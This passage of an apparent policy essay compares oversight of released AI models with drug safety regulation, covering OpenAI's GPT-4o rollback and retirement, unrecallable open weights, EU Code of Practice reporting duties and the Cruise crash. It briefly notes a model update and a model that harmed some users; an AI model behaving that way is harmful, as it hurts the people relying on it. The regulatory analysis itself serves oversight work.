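A rollback discards the good parts of an update with the bad. The April update also included changes meant to improve ChatGPT's use of memory and give it fresher data. OpenAI met stronger resistance when it removed GPT-4o altogether in August 2025. It soon restored the model for paying users, some of whom preferred its warmth or needed time to move their creative work (OpenAI, 2026). When it announced the model's final retirement for February 2026, users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

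By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o on a given day, but The Decoder points out that this could still be hundreds of thousands of users, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions. Sam Altman said that some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm "they really didn't want". Regulators face the same conflict when a drug helps most patients and injures a few. They can often keep it available to those who need it most, with warnings and check-ups. A provider could similarly offer an old model only to adults who ask for it, although the people most attached to it may also be the most at risk.

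OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT but, at the time, left it available through the interface other companies use to build on its models. A regulator that wants a model off the market therefore has to check every way people can access it.

A developer cannot recall published weights. When a drug company recalls a batch, pharmacies send back the boxes, and any tablets left in people's homes eventually expire. A downloaded model does not expire, and its developer usually doesn't know who has it. In 2024 Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, but copies stayed available elsewhere. A developer can publish a warning or a corrected version, and hosting companies can stop offering the old one, but anyone who wants to keep using it can. Publishing weights therefore requires stronger evidence of safety than releasing a hosted model. One example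 safeguard in the Code of Practice is for the provider to start with vetted users, widen access as monitoring results come in, and hold back the weights at first.

### When the Code calls for action

Under Measure 7.6 of the safety chapter that the European Commission published, providers must update their Model Report, the risk report they file with the AI Office, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

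- A condition has arisen that the provider had itself said would undermine its case.
- The model's capabilities, behaviour or access to tools have changed materially, or soon will.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different products.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New research shows that the original tests were inaccurate or out of date.

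The fourth covers other companies' models, so a failure in one provider's model can require its competitors to re-examine their own. A provider that deliberately changes its model must finish a full new risk assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", and the AI Office must receive the new report within five business days after the company approves it internally.

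These rules were not yet in force and probably would not have stopped the April update. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and its tests looked good, so it would probably have seen no reason for a new report. They work best for changes that a provider already recognises as risky.

Providers must also send an updated report on their most capable models every six months. They are exempt if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The first exemption would make little sense for medicines, because companies submit periodic reports to cover new evidence about a drug whose molecule stays the same. An unchanged chatbot can likewise become riskier if millions of people start to use it for therapy. This change in use is one of the five grounds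 above, but the provider has to notice it and judge that it matters.

If a provider finds that a systemic risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may also request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an official evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers there.

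### Who should hold the reports and decide

The provider has the logs, and only it can replace a hosted model within days, so it needs the authority to act without waiting for anyone else. But it loses users and revenue by acting, and the April launch shows how easily a product's popularity can outweigh staff doubts. A provider that decides not to act on a signal should at least record why, as European drug regulators do when they decline to confirm one.

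Drug regulators do not rely on companies to find most signals. From February 2018, the EU required some companies to search EudraVigilance for signals about their own drugs. By the end of 2025, they had sent 61 separate notifications. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one, and the EU has dropped the requirement. These figures somewhat understate the companies' contribution, because the scheme covered a limited list of substances and companies could instead report signals through periodic reports or applications to change a label. Still, regulators had the same reports and needed little help from the companies. The AI Office is in a much weaker position because it has no equivalent database.

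The European Commission can demand evidence from providers. Article 92 of the EU AI Act also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to the model's source code. Using these powers takes skilled staff. In 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI warned that nobody at the Commission's AI Office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments. They recommended higher pay and faster recruitment, as at Britain's AI Security Institute.

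Regulators have conflicts of interest too. David Graham, who led the FDA's study of rofecoxib, told the Senate that the division which had approved a drug was often the biggest obstacle to acting on its harms. The AI Office doesn't approve models before release, so it has fewer past decisions to defend, but it is part of the European Commission, which also wants Europe's AI industry to grow.

An independent body could investigate the most serious cases without either conflict. The US National Transportation Safety Board does this for plane crashes. It can demand evidence and publish its findings, but leaves rules and penalties to other agencies. European drug safety divides the work similarly. PRAC recommends, a second committee reviews its advice on drugs with an EU-wide licence, and the Commission takes the binding decision. For AI, it would make sense for providers to act first and tell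 the AI Office the same day. The AI Office would hold the reports and have the power to overrule providers, and independent investigators would examine deaths and other grave cases. The investigators would have little real independence, however, if they needed the provider's permission to see logs.

Public access lets outsiders check all three. Anyone can look up summaries of the reports in EudraVigilance, which covered 4,525 active substances by the end of 2025, and PRAC publishes its agendas, minutes and recommendations. Under the Code, the AI Office sees the full Model Report, but providers publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code does not require anyone to publish serious incident reports. Publishing the number of reports by type of harm, model and month, with the outcome of each investigation, would let researchers look for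 patterns without exposing anyone's conversations.

### What regulators have done with AI incident reports

Self-driving cars provide the clearest example of a regulator acting on an incident. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The driverless car struck her, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. The state said Cruise had not at first shown it the footage of the dragging; Cruise disputed this. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency because its crash reports had left out the dragging. The authorities could correct the record because there was video of the crash, but with a chatbot the only comparable record may be a log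 that the provider holds.

The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents and may open investigations, but there is no public sign that it has used Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. It also does not appear to have published the serious incident reports it has received, or their number.
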